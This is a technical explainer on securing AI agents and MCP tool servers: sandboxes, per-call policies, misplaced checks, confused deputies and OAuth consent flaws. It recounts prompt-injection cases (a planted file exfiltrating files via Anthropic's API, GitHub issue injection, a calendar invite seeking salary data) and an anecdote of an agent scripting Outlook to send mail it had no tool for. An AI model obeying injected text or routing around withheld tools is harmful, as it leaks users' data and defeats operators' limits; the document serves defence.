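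Isolation also hid Cowork's activity from the companies using it. Their security software, which monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour, could detect only a single process and not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic's process sandbox doesn't run natively on Windows, but Microsoft made its Execution Containers (MXC) generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026 (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Execution Containers GA*, 2026). Developers declare the file, network, process and user-interface access a program needs, and an isolation backend enforces the declaration while the program runs (CodeReport Global, *Microsoft MXC 1.0*, 2026).

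### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, first developed for web browsers. It has no instructions for opening files or connecting to websites, so a program can do these things only by calling functions that the surrounding runtime supplies. The runtime can therefore control all of the program's outside access.

Microsoft released Wassette, which applies this to tools, in August 2025. Wassette is an MCP server that loads tools as WebAssembly components and runs each one in a sandbox. As Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) explains, components can't access system resources without explicit permission. A policy for `fetch_url` could be as short as this:

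```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Fetches competitors' prices"
permissions:
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "prices.example.com"
```

The component could contact only that host. It couldn't read files or environment variables, because the policy doesn't mention them. If it tried, the operation would fail and Wassette would log the attempt. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* lists permissions for storage, network hosts and environment variables, and lists memory limits as planned. It lists no permission for starting other programs.

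Each component has its own policy. If the developer compiled `fetch_url` and `send_mail` as separate components, the company could approve the price site for `fetch_url` and the mail server for `send_mail`. AgentBound can't separate them this way because it uses one server-wide list of hosts.

The main drawback is that developers have to rewrite existing MCP servers as WebAssembly components, as Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for Wassette confirms. According to GitPedia's *Wassette*, a copy of the project's page from June 2026, the latest release was version 0.4.0 from February, and Microsoft still warned that the software was not ready for production.

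Wassette's way of granting permissions also carries a risk. Microsoft recommends asking the agent for a permission in plain language, and the model then calls a tool such as `grant-network-permission`. If a web page contained an injected instruction to approve another host for `fetch_url`, the model could call the same tool. The sandbox would then enforce the attacker's grant just as it enforces Maya's. The host application could require the user to confirm these calls, or the company could set permissions from the command line and deny the model access to the granting tools.

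### A separate policy for each call

All these boundaries apply the same policy to every call until somebody changes it. But a developer may want an agent to publish one project on GitHub and keep another private, using the same tools for both. Adam and colleagues at Brown University built a prototype that changes the policy from call to call.

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and considers every path the program could take. The alternative is to run a tool and watch it, as *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does inside a WebAssembly sandbox. Watching shows what the tool did with the inputs tried, so it can miss an effect that another input would trigger. Static analysis covers those inputs too, but it also reports effects that may never occur in practice.

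The Brown analysis looks for calls to library functions that write a file or contact a website. The kernel's `write` operation is too general to be useful, because programs use it for files, network connections and messages between processes. If code bypasses the libraries and uses such operations directly, the system must either reject it or assume it has very broad effects.

From there, the system works as follows:

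1. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox and runs the analysis, which produces a list of effects called a synopsis.
2. The tool server sends the synopsis to the host when the two connect.
3. Before each call, a policy engine in the host compares the synopsis with the policy for that call. It refuses the call if the tool has a forbidden effect that no sandbox controls.
4. If the call can go ahead, the host adds a sandbox configuration to it, such as permission to write only in `~/workspace`.
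5. Just before the effect happens, the sandbox checks the actual path or network address against that configuration.

The small sandboxes are necessary because the analysis can't predict a function's arguments. If a call supplies the path, the analysis has to treat the function as able to write anywhere, including to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when the user opens a terminal.

Most of the sandboxes are thin wrappers around library functions. Shell commands need more than a wrapper because they start other programs. The prototype keeps a command's file changes in a temporary layer, checks them when the command finishes, and sends its network traffic through a proxy that limits which domains it can reach.

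The tool's developer still has to add the sandboxes, and the researchers don't trust the developer to do it correctly. So a second analysis checks that every effect goes through a sandbox, that the host's configuration reaches that sandbox, and that no other code could alter the configuration before it gets there. An effect without a sandbox stays in the synopsis as unrestricted, so forgetting a sandbox leads to refused calls, whereas in Grackle it leads to extra access.

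### The `write_file` example

The researchers tried this on a real MCP server for software development. They added the undisclosed metrics report to its `write_file` function, imitating a recent data leak in the agent software OpenClaw. In simplified form, the function looks like this once the developer has wrapped the file write:

```python
def write_file(path, content, sandbox_config):
    metrics.send("write_file", len(content))
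    sandbox.write(path, content, sandbox_config)
```

Before the change, the synopsis contained three entries:

```
path    -> file write
content -> file write
content -> network write
```

The third entry reveals the metrics report, but it is broader than what the function actually does. The function sends only the length of the content, while the synopsis records only that the content influences a network message.

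Suppose the user's policy allows network traffic unless the session involves sensitive data, and allows file writes inside the workspace for editing tasks. Without the sandbox, the host has to refuse `write_file` even for an open-source project, because nothing keeps the function's writes inside the workspace. The sandbox lets the host allow the call, because it checks the path and blocks writes outside the workspace, such as one to `.bashrc`.

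For a proprietary project, the metrics line is still an unrestricted network effect, so the system's rules require the host to refuse the whole call. The user's code stays private, but the user can't save the file with this tool unless the developer removes the metrics or puts them in a separate sandbox.

### Three scenarios, four protections

Adam and colleagues tested the prototype on three scenarios, each with an intended variant that should run and a harmful one that the protection should block.

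In the first, a developer asks the model to test a connection, save an access key in a settings file called `.env`, and add instructions to `.bashrc`. In the harmful variant, the model guesses the wrong folder for `.env`. In the second, the developer works on an open-source library and a proprietary application through the same server, and the harmful variant adds the hidden metrics report. In the third, the agent copies a `.env` file into a project and later publishes the project with `git push`. The file contains only debugging settings in the intended variant and a secret key in the harmful one.

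In the table, the first result in each cell is for the intended variant and the second for the harmful one.

| Protection | `.env` file | Sensitive code | `git push` | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed, allowed | Allowed, allowed | Allowed, allowed | 3 of 6 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | Blocked, blocked | Allowed, allowed | Allowed, allowed | 3 of 6 |
| Static analysis alone | Blocked, blocked | Allowed, blocked | Allowed, blocked | 5 of 6 |
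| Analysis with a sandbox for each effect | Allowed, blocked | Allowed, blocked | Allowed, blocked | 6 of 6 |

The fixed sandbox was Anthropic's runtime, and it handled no more cases correctly than having no protection did. Its policy blocked writes to files such as `.bashrc`, including a change the user wanted, but allowed the network traffic that leaked the metrics and the key. Stricter settings would have replaced some errors with others. Denying all network access would have stopped both leaks but also blocked the legitimate `git push`.

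Static analysis alone did almost as well as the full system by this count, but it made the host refuse every shell command once the session contained the secret key. The full system can instead hide `.env` from the `git push` command and publish the rest of the project.

The `git push` result depends on recognising that the file is sensitive, and the test didn't measure that. The researchers assumed an "oracle" that supplies a correct policy before each call, and they made the agent aware of the file's contents. In practice, a person or a model would have to write these policies and would make the kinds of errors found in tests of Progent. A perfect score on six hand-picked cases shows that the mechanism can express the right decision, but it is little evidence of how often the mechanism would reach that decision.

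The researchers also ran the sessions once without protection, using two small Claude models, and replayed the recorded messages under each protection. Replaying makes the comparison fair because every protection is tested on the same calls. But it can't show how a model would respond to a refusal, for example by finding another route or abandoning the task. The paper gives no measurements of delay.

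All the tests used one server written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make a program's effects comparatively easy to classify. Many tool servers are written in Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would probably have to refuse more legitimate calls. The analysis also can't follow a call into another system. For `query_db`, it could detect the connection to the database but not whether the query reads the sales table or deletes it.

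The operator of a remote server could send the synopsis of a harmless program and run a different one. To detect this, the host needs remote attestation, in which special hardware on the server proves which program is running. The necessary hardware exists, but the prototype doesn't include attestation. Without it, the synopsis is only as trustworthy as the server's operator, much like an MCP annotation.

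A refusal partway through a task can also leave the task half done, for instance if one call deletes an old file and the call to write its replacement is refused. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the calls for one request as a transaction, so that either every change takes effect or none does.

### What a list of domains can't distinguish

Even the combined system filters web access by domain, so it can't allow one function of a site and block another. Adam and colleagues give the example of a social media site, where an agent holding sensitive data might safely read a post but could disclose the data by publishing one.

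An outside report to Anthropic showed how attackers can exploit this in Claude Cowork. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork must contact to work. The virtual machine had worked as designed. Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowed domain as a "capability grant", because approving the domain approves every function available there.

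Anthropic's fix was a proxy that reads requests to this domain and accepts only those with the credential issued to that virtual machine. This stops uploads to other accounts, but it requires knowledge of the service that a general-purpose sandbox doesn't have. Claude Code's default proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the hostname the program gives. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to disguise its destination, and that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let that code send data out.

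An experimental option in Claude Code protects credentials by having the proxy decrypt traffic. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy inserts the key only in requests to approved hosts. A command that leaks its environment variables therefore leaks only the placeholder. But the option adds no check on the content of requests, so it wouldn't stop a command from using the key to publish something at an approved host.

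The right boundary for the sales plugin therefore depends on which rules stay the same from task to task. No report needs the payroll folder, so a fixed sandbox can hide it with little risk of blocking legitimate work. A limit on recipients is harder to enforce against the plugin's own code, because the company needs a proxy that can read the message or a mail service that restricts recipients itself.

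## Checks applied at the wrong layer

A sandbox can hide a payroll folder because the kernel handles every attempt to open a file, whichever program makes it. Many checks run further from the resource and evaluate a call by a description of it, such as a tool's name, a file path or the text of a query or shell command. Such a check can run as written on every call and still allow the harm it was meant to prevent.

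Write *d*(*c*) for the description of a call *c* that the check receives, and *e*(*c*) for what the call does. The company wants only effects from an acceptable set *E*, but the check can only compare descriptions with an approved set *D*. It protects the company if two conditions hold:

1. Every approved description leads to an acceptable effect: *d*(*c*) ∈ *D* ⇒ *e*(*c*) ∈ *E*.
2. Every route to an effect outside *E* goes through the check.

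Grackle's faulty functions had no check at all. In the cases below the check is there, but one of these conditions fails.

### Removing a tool from the list

At the MCP Dev Summit in Toronto, held on 5 and 6 October (Linux Foundation, *Schedule*, 2026), Michael Forrester of Accenture told a story about an employee who wanted an agent to send email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a PowerShell script and sent the message through Outlook with the employee's own access.

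Ben Greenberg (2026), who retells the story in *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, adds that Forrester didn't regard such cases as security violations, because the agent used capabilities already on an approved machine. That is right if nobody had got round to setting up a mail tool, since the agent then broke no rule. But if the company had left the tool out to stop the agent from sending mail, the rule failed, although no software malfunctioned. The story is a second-hand anecdote and isn't evidence of how often this happens, but any agent with a shell on an employee's machine could do the same.

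Greenberg advises starting from the action and listing every way an agent could perform it. For email, there are at least four:

- The MCP tool, which a gateway can control.
- The shell, where a script can use the local mail program.
- The browser, if the user is already signed in to webmail.
- Any access token in the agent's environment that carries a mail scope.

The next step is to record whose identity the mail service receives on each route. The MCP tool might use an application account with narrow rights, while the shell and the browser use the employee's account, which has all of the employee's permissions. A gateway can't stop traffic that doesn't pass through it, so Greenberg wants the mail service itself to refuse disallowed requests.

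If an agent sends mail through an employee's Outlook, the mail service receives an ordinary request from that employee, who is allowed to send mail. The service can't block the agent without blocking the employee too. The company therefore has to give the agent its own account, which the service can restrict. It also has to use a sandbox to keep the agent out of the employee's Outlook and signed-in browser, because the agent could otherwise still act through them.

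The tool list can't settle even the calls that do go through the gateway. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a gateway that shows a tool to a user if there is any set of circumstances in which the policy would permit a call:

listed(*user*, *tool*) ⇔ there is some *arguments* with permitted(*user*, *tool*, *arguments*)

If Maya may email only Tom, `send_mail` appears on her list, and the gateway checks the call again once it has the recipient. This later check helps with the first condition above but not with the second, because a PowerShell script sends no tool call to the gateway.

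### Comparing file paths as text

The MCP project publishes a reference server for file access, which many people install unmodified. Users give it a list of allowed directories. In mid-2025, the server checked whether a file was inside an allowed directory by testing whether the file's path started with the same characters as the directory's path.

The security blog Embrace The Red explains in *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* that a user who allowed `/mnt/finance/data` also allowed `/mnt/finance/data-archived`, because the second path begins with the first. Approving `/reports/templates` for the sales plugin would likewise have opened a neighbouring folder called `/reports/templates-old`. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the flaw first. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) rates it as high severity, at 7.3 out of 10, and recommends upgrading to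 version 2025.7.1.

*GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) describes a companion flaw, also reported by Beber, that involves symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder somewhere else. Suppose `/reports/templates/latest.txt` is a link to a file in the payroll folder. Any text comparison would place its path inside the approved directory, but opening it opens the payroll file.

The two flaws have the same severity score and the same fixed version, but only the second is really about the layer. A developer can repair the prefix comparison where it stands, by comparing whole folder names instead of characters. No comparison of text can deal with links, because the same path can open different files depending on what is on the disk. The program first has to find out from the operating system where the path leads. In Python, a check that handles both problems could look like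 this:

```python
root = os.path.realpath("/reports/templates")
target = os.path.realpath(path)
allowed = os.path.commonpath([root, target]) == root
```

`realpath` follows any links, and `commonpath` compares complete folder names. A small gap remains if another program can write to the folder, because it could replace an ordinary file with a link between the check and the server opening the file. Closing that gap requires the kernel to apply the limit as it opens the file, which Linux can do on request. AgentBound's container provides much the same protection more simply, because the payroll folder doesn't exist inside it.

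According to Embrace The Red, the reference server's developers fixed the prefix flaw while rewriting much of the server for another feature. The blog calls it a classic type of vulnerability that MCP servers often reintroduce. In April 2026, *Submit #803495*, LargeW's report to the vulnerability database VulDB, described the same comparison in a different filesystem server. That server first converted each path to its absolute form, which deals with paths that use `..` to climb out of a folder, but then checked only how the result began. One helper function made this check for reading, writing, deleting, moving, copying and listing files, so the mistake exposed all of these operations, but the developer only has to correct one line to fix them.

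### Reading a query to decide whether it writes

Suppose the company wants `query_db` to read data and never change it. The simplest rule is for the tool server to accept only queries that begin with `SELECT`, the SQL word for retrieving rows. But the first word doesn't determine everything a query does, because a `SELECT` can call a function stored in the database that deletes rows. Rejecting queries that contain words such as `DELETE` also fails, because the word is in the stored function, not the query.

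A better method is to open a read-only transaction before passing on the query. The database then interprets the query and rejects any changes itself. But the read-only mode is set on the same connection that carries the model's query, so the query may be able to turn it off. If the tool server accepts several statements in one piece of text, one of them can end the transaction, and the rest then run with the login's normal rights.

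The fix is to restrict the plugin's database account. If the account can only read the sales tables, the limit holds whatever happens to the transaction. Read-only transactions are still worth keeping as protection against mistakes, and the tool server should accept only one statement at a time. Some databases let a stored function run with its author's rights instead of the caller's, so the administrator also has to deny the account permission to run any such function that changes data.

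Limits on rows also belong in the database. Keycard sells a gateway that can allow one tool on a server and refuse the next, but its *Allow one tool, deny the next* says that the resource itself has to enforce any limit on which rows a permitted query returns. The advice carries some weight because Keycard has an interest in gateways doing as much as possible. For the sales plugin, this means the database needs the requesting manager's identity before it can hide other managers' regions.

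Moving a rule into the database helps only if the database checks everything its query language can do. An advisory of 16 July 2026, reproduced in the *Common Weakness Enumeration* of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, concerns ArcadeDB, an ordinary database and not a tool server. ArcadeDB's statement for importing data from an address didn't require administrator rights, and the database didn't validate the address. Giving a signed-in user access to data through SQL commands therefore also let that user make the database server read its own local files or send requests to other machines. The fix is to require the right privileges and validate the address. A sandbox around the database process would limit the damage from other statements that lack these checks.

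A company can also avoid judging queries by replacing the function that accepts any SQL with one such as `sales_total(month, region)`, whose query is fixed in the plugin's code. The model then supplies only two values, which are easy to check. Surapani and colleagues recommend this general direction. They want typed arguments with fixed bounds, and they criticise functions such as `execute_command` whose schemas set no limits on what the text may do. The drawback is that Maya could ask only the questions the developer had foreseen.

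### Matching shell commands against patterns

Coding agents often let users allow or forbid shell commands by pattern, so that routine commands run without an approval prompt. A user might allow anything that starts with `git log` and forbid anything that contains `rm`, the command for deleting files.

Text is weaker evidence for a shell command than for a path, because the shell is a programming language. Before running a line, the shell fills in variables and may split the line into several commands, so the program that runs may not appear in the text. `find`, which searches for files, can also delete the ones it finds. A ban on `rm` leaves open every other way of deleting a file, including a short script that the agent writes itself, like the one the agent in Forrester's story wrote to send mail.

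Fail-safe defaults favour a list of allowed commands over a list of forbidden ones, but some harmless-looking entries allow almost anything. For example, `npm test` runs whatever commands a JavaScript project defines as its tests. If the agent can edit the project, it can change those commands, and the entry will still match.

Developers can improve the matching by having the host break a compound line into its separate commands and check each one. The host can also start the program directly with a list of arguments and no shell, so that the symbols for joining commands have no special meaning. Neither measure controls what the program does once it is running. That requires a boundary in the operating system, which suppliers of coding agents now offer. GitHub, for example, made local sandboxing for its coding assistant Copilot generally available on 7 October 2026. Lee (2026), in *Governance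 Is Getting Bundled Too. Your Evidence Shouldn't Be*, notes that the sandboxing costs nothing extra and that organisations can enforce restrictions their developers can't weaken.

With a sandbox in place, patterns only have to determine when to prompt the user. A wrong match then either causes an unnecessary prompt or allows a command that still can't reach the payroll folder. This holds only if a pattern match can't turn off the sandbox. When Claude Code's default settings let an allowed command run again outside the sandbox, the pattern check on the command's text is the only barrier.

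### One refused call at five enforcement points

Each of these cases compares a misplaced check with a repair elsewhere, but each involves a different resource. Surapani and colleagues keep the attack the same and change where the check is applied. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

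When everything works, the host first records the task's scope, which is reading one week of the calendar. The assistant lists the meetings, and the host labels the invitation text as untrusted. The model then proposes to look up the salary, and the check blocks the lookup because the personnel system is outside the task and the request came from untrusted text. The check also blocks the email the model proposes next, and records the decision. The user can later confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow what the task allows.

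The outcome for the email changes when the check runs elsewhere:

| Where the check runs | What it can base the decision on | What happens to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | It can block the call, but can't trace it to the invitation unless another component supplies that information. A sub-agent that calls the mail tool directly avoids the check. |
| In a wrapper around the mail tool | The recipient | It can refuse all outside addresses, but can't tell this message from one the user asked for. |
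| At a gateway in front of the mail service | A valid token and an outside recipient | It has to refuse all outside mail or let this message through. |
| In the program that coordinates the agent | The task and the origin of each argument | It refuses because the task doesn't include sending mail and the request came from untrusted text. |
| At the mail service | The final request and its credential | It can refuse even if the call bypassed the coordinating program. |

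Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single placement provides both a view of the whole workflow and control over the boundary, and they recommend combining several. A guard near the model would remove tools that the task clearly doesn't need, a wrapper would validate arguments, and a gateway would apply the resource's rules. A sandbox would limit effects on the machine, and the service would confirm the final operation.

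The comparison is a worked example, and nobody ran the attack against five real systems. It is also an easy case in one respect, because the user asked only for a summary. Any check that treated the task as read-only could have refused the email without tracing its arguments. Tracing where a value came from matters more for a task like Maya's report, where sending mail is legitimate and the check has to establish who supplied the address. The setup in the last row also offers less protection than it appears to. If the mail service receives the user's ordinary token, it must, like the gateway, either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. It can stop a call that bypassed the coordinating program only if the call breaks a rule that the service can apply with the information it has.

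### Which layer can decide

The layer that can decide correctly depends on the resource and the rule. The table shows that layer for the resources in the sales plugin and for shell commands, along with what an earlier check can contribute.

| Resource and rule | Layer that can decide | Useful earlier check |
|---|---|---|
| Files: only the template folder | The operating system, after following links | Show the user the path before the call |
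| Database: read the sales tables, change nothing | The database, through the login's permissions | Refuse queries that the task doesn't need |
| Database: only Maya's regions | The database, if it receives her identity | Fill in the region from her profile |
| Web: only one supplier's site | A firewall or proxy outside the plugin | Compare the address with the user's request |
| Web: read posts but don't publish | The site itself, or a proxy that understands its requests | Offer only a function for reading |
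| Mail: only colleagues | The mail service, under the agent's own account | Refuse an outside address before the call leaves the host |
| Mail: only the person Maya meant | The host, which has her request | None is needed |
| Shell: no changes outside the project | The operating system around the process | Ask before unusual commands |

The second mail rule is the exception in the table because it depends on what Maya wanted. The mail service may be able to check that Tom and the head of personnel are both colleagues, but it can't check which of them should get the March figures.

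### What the back end doesn't know

The main argument against moving every check to the resource is that the back end has the exact query or message, but usually not the task behind it, and sometimes not even the person. Surapani and colleagues examine Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service in which each agent runs under a role with its own permissions. Every call goes through a permission check at the level of actions and resources, which they count as a real form of complete mediation. But nothing in the role represents the person the agent is acting for. An MCP server with standard sign-in has a similar gap, since the token's scopes don't describe the task.

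The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify the checks that failed above. The prefix comparison didn't need to be in the tool server, because it used no information about the user's task. It applied a fixed rule about a resource, which the operating system could have applied more reliably. The same goes for a rule that a database is read-only. An early check is worth making, despite its weaker position, when it uses information that later layers lack, most importantly the user's request.

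Early and late checks therefore serve different purposes. For Maya's report, the host could allow mail only to Tom, while the mail service lets the agent's account write only to colleagues. If an injected instruction gets past the host's check, or the agent finds a way around it, the figures may reach the wrong colleague but not a competitor. This works only if the agent can't use Maya's own account, which has no such limit.

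More checks also add delay. A database permission check takes microseconds, according to Surapani and colleagues, whereas reasoning about the task and the origin of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They expect some sessions to contain hundreds of calls. At 100 milliseconds per check, 200 calls would add 20 seconds. Surapani and colleagues suggest giving low-risk calls a light check and keeping the full evaluation for new or risky ones, but an attacker may then try to make a dangerous call look routine. The speed of checks at the resource is a good reason to put fixed rules there and leave the slower checks for questions about purpose.

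Tests also need to check the effect. If a company has removed `send_mail` to stop an agent from sending email, an automated test that inspects the tool list will pass, as it would have in Forrester's story. It is more useful to have the agent try to email a test address from a machine set up like an employee's, then check whether a message arrives.

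## Confused deputies: borrowed authority in tool calls

When an agent sends mail through an employee's Outlook, the mail service can't distinguish a message the employee wanted from one prompted by a stranger's web page. An agent that uses the employee's access on the stranger's behalf is a confused deputy. The problem is much older than language models, and the paper that named it also proposed the remedy that some recent agent systems now use.

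### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, named the problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true story" about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

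Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. Tymshare added a way for a program to specify which of its two authorities it was using. This would have stopped the overwrite, but some programs soon needed more than two, and the idea didn't extend easily to things other than files.

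The underlying fault, as Hardy puts it, was that the compiler "serves two masters". Write *A*(*p*) for the set of actions that *p* may perform. Whenever the compiler opened a file, the operating system checked that

*action* ∈ *A*(compiler).

This was the right test for the statistics. But the user had requested the debugging output, so the system should have tested whether *action* ∈ *A*(user) instead of relying on another party's authority. It couldn't, because the user had supplied only a file name and nothing linked that name to the user's own access.

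In Hardy's solution, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user who has no capability for (SYSX)BILL can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler keeps its own capability for the statistics file, and its code uses that one to write statistics and the user's to write the output.

In 2011, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported the same fault between Android apps. An app that lacked a permission could message an app that had it and get that app to use the permission on its behalf. They proposed reducing the receiving app's permissions to *A*(sender) ∩ *A*(receiver) while it handled the message. That rule would have protected Tymshare's billing data, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics file, which users had no permission to write.

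### Three forms in tool systems

Tool systems have at least three kinds of confused deputy, which differ in whose access the deputy borrows.

| Deputy | Who makes the request | Whose access the deputy uses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | A user who names an output file | The compiler's own |
| A model that reads outside text | Whoever wrote the text | The user's |
| A tool server with one account | Any user of the server | The server's own |
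| An MCP proxy with one OAuth identity | A host that the user never approved | The user's, through an earlier approval of the proxy |

### A model acting for a stranger

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a confused deputy attack using GitHub's official MCP server, in a post titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Its researchers planted instructions in an issue, a kind of bug report, on a public code repository. The repository's owner then asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent followed the planted instructions, read the owner's private repositories, and published what it found in a pull request on the public repository.

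The researchers staged this attack on their own test repositories, but the conditions were ordinary. Anybody can file an issue on a public repository. The attacker had no access to the private repositories, but the agent held the owner's token, which covered them all. GitHub's checks correctly allowed the agent's requests, because the owner was entitled to read the private repositories and open a pull request. Invariant Labs didn't consider this a flaw in the server's code.

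Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, and they suggest addressing it by recording both who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. A permission check needs both records, because the first determines what access is available and the second determines whether the content behind a request is entitled to use it. In the Invariant Labs attack, GitHub had only the record of who passed authority to whom.

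### One service account for every user

The second form needs no injected text or deception. If the intern asks the sales plugin for Maya's regions, the plugin runs the query under its shared database login and the database returns the rows. A guard on `query_db` could refuse the request, but if that guard is missing, a back end that receives only a shared key, like Grackle's, can't block the request in its place.

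Confused deputies often arise when a plugin is used beyond its first installation. According to the MCP specification's authorization page, a server that runs as a subprocess on a user's machine should take its credentials from the environment, such as a database password in an environment variable. That is reasonable while the only user is the person who supplied the password. If the company later moves the plugin to a shared machine with the same variable, every caller gets that person's access.

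*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) found that 29% of the servers relied on static tokens or API keys, in addition to the 41% with no authentication. When several people share a key, the server can't use it to identify which of them is making a call. Many keys belong to a single user, so 29% is an upper limit on the share of these servers with the shared-key problem.

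Most of the servers without authentication that Zhou and colleagues sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal server for customer records. It used its own access for every caller, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

The remedy is to send the user's identity to the back end, so that the database tests whether *action* ∈ *A*(Maya). One standard method is token exchange. The tool server presents Maya's token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and receives a second token that still names Maya but is intended for the back end. The second token can also name the agent as the party acting for her, which lets a mail service apply stricter rules to the agent than to her.

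The plugin may still need its own account. If it keeps a usage log that Maya can't edit, it has to write the log with its own access, as Hardy's compiler did with its statistics. The developer then chooses a credential for each operation in the code, where a reviewer can check the choice.

### One OAuth identity for many hosts

The third form arises while a user is signing in. Many tool servers are proxies for another service, such as GitHub, and need the user's permission to use it. In OAuth, an application requesting this permission has a client ID, which identifies it, and a redirect address, to which the user's browser returns afterwards with a short-lived authorization code. The application exchanges this code for an access token.

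GitHub, Google, Azure and most other sign-in providers expect developers to register each application in advance. They don't support dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself automatically. No server operator could register every chat application and coding assistant by hand, so FastMCP's *OAuth Proxy* registers once with a provider such as GitHub and lets any number of these hosts register with the proxy.

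Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* sets out the messages involved. For Maya and a GitHub proxy, the normal flow goes like this:

1. Maya's host registers with the proxy and receives its own client ID.
2. The host opens Maya's browser at the proxy, which sends her on to GitHub under the proxy's client ID.
3. GitHub asks whether she approves the proxy. She agrees, and GitHub remembers her answer with a cookie in her browser.
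4. GitHub sends her browser back to the proxy with a code, which the proxy exchanges for a GitHub token.
5. The proxy creates a code of its own and sends her browser to the host's redirect address with it.
6. The host exchanges this second code for a token to the MCP server.

GitHub can't distinguish between the hosts that use the proxy, so Maya's approval in step 3 covers all of them. An attacker can register a host whose redirect address is the attacker's own website, then send Maya a link that starts the flow. When she opens it, GitHub finds the cookie and skips the consent prompt, and in step 5 the proxy sends the code to the attacker's site. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then call the MCP server as Maya, who may have noticed only a few quick redirects.

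The missing check belongs in step 2. Before contacting GitHub, the proxy has to ask Maya whether this host may act for her. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the current specification, requires a proxy with a fixed client ID to obtain consent for each dynamically registered host. According to the best-practices page, the proxy keeps a list of approved client IDs for each user, and its consent page shows the host's name, the GitHub permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The proxy refuses any request whose redirect address doesn't exactly match the registered one.

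The address is better evidence of a host's identity than the name, because a host that registers itself can use any name. Cloudflare tells developers to show the destination's hostname on the consent page. This helps less with desktop hosts, which usually receive the code at `localhost`, the user's own computer. An attacker's program on that computer could use the same address.

MCP's maintainers deprecated dynamic client registration in July 2026. They now prefer that a host use, as its client ID, the web address where it publishes its details. This ties the host to a domain, but an attacker can own a domain too, so a proxy with a single GitHub identity still needs to ask the user about each host.

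### FastMCP's consent check, missing and then misplaced

FastMCP's proxy mishandled user approval twice. Before version 2.13.0, it didn't ask for approval. Miggo, a security company, traces that flaw to the proxy's `authorize` function, which didn't verify that the user had approved the host making the request. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (29 October 2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8 out of 10.

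The second flaw, CVE-2026-27124, became public on 31 March 2026. By then the proxy had a consent page but didn't check who had answered it. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), a record kept by the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, reproduces the full advisory. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker connects a malicious host to an ordinary MCP server and approves it on the consent page, in the attacker's own browser.
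2. The proxy redirects that browser to GitHub. The attacker copies the GitHub address without opening it.
3. The attacker gets Maya to open the address. She is signed in to GitHub and has used this MCP server before.
4. GitHub skips its question and sends Maya's browser to the proxy with a code for her account.
5. The proxy accepts the code and sends one of its own to the attacker's host.

The proxy did check something in step 5. Each sign-in carries a random value called `state`, which connects the answer from GitHub to the request that prompted it, and this value was valid. The proxy therefore knew that somebody had approved the host and that the code belonged to Maya. It never checked that the approval had come from her browser. In simplified form, the callback function needed the second test below:

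```python
def callback(request):
    pending = sign_ins.get(request.state)
    if pending is None:
        return error("unknown sign-in")
    if request.cookies.get("consent") != pending.browser_secret:
        return error("a different browser gave consent")
    return send_code_to(pending.host)
```

The proxy sets the cookie when a user approves a host. Maya's browser wouldn't have it, so the sign-in would stop there. MCP's best-practices page calls for the same comparison and says the proxy must not set the cookie until the user approves. Otherwise, opening the consent page would count as consent.

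According to the advisory, GitHub was not at fault for skipping its consent prompt, since many providers do this for applications the user has already approved. The reporter tested only the GitHub integration but concluded from the source code that every provider that skips consent was open to the same attack. GitLab's entry for *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) lists all versions before 3.2.0 as affected.

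Other proxies have related flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth, of which 81 also obtained access to another service on the user's behalf. All 119 had at least one flaw, and they had 325 in total. In one type of flaw, the proxy stores the host's redirect address unprotected inside the `state` value, so an attacker can change the address and receive the code.

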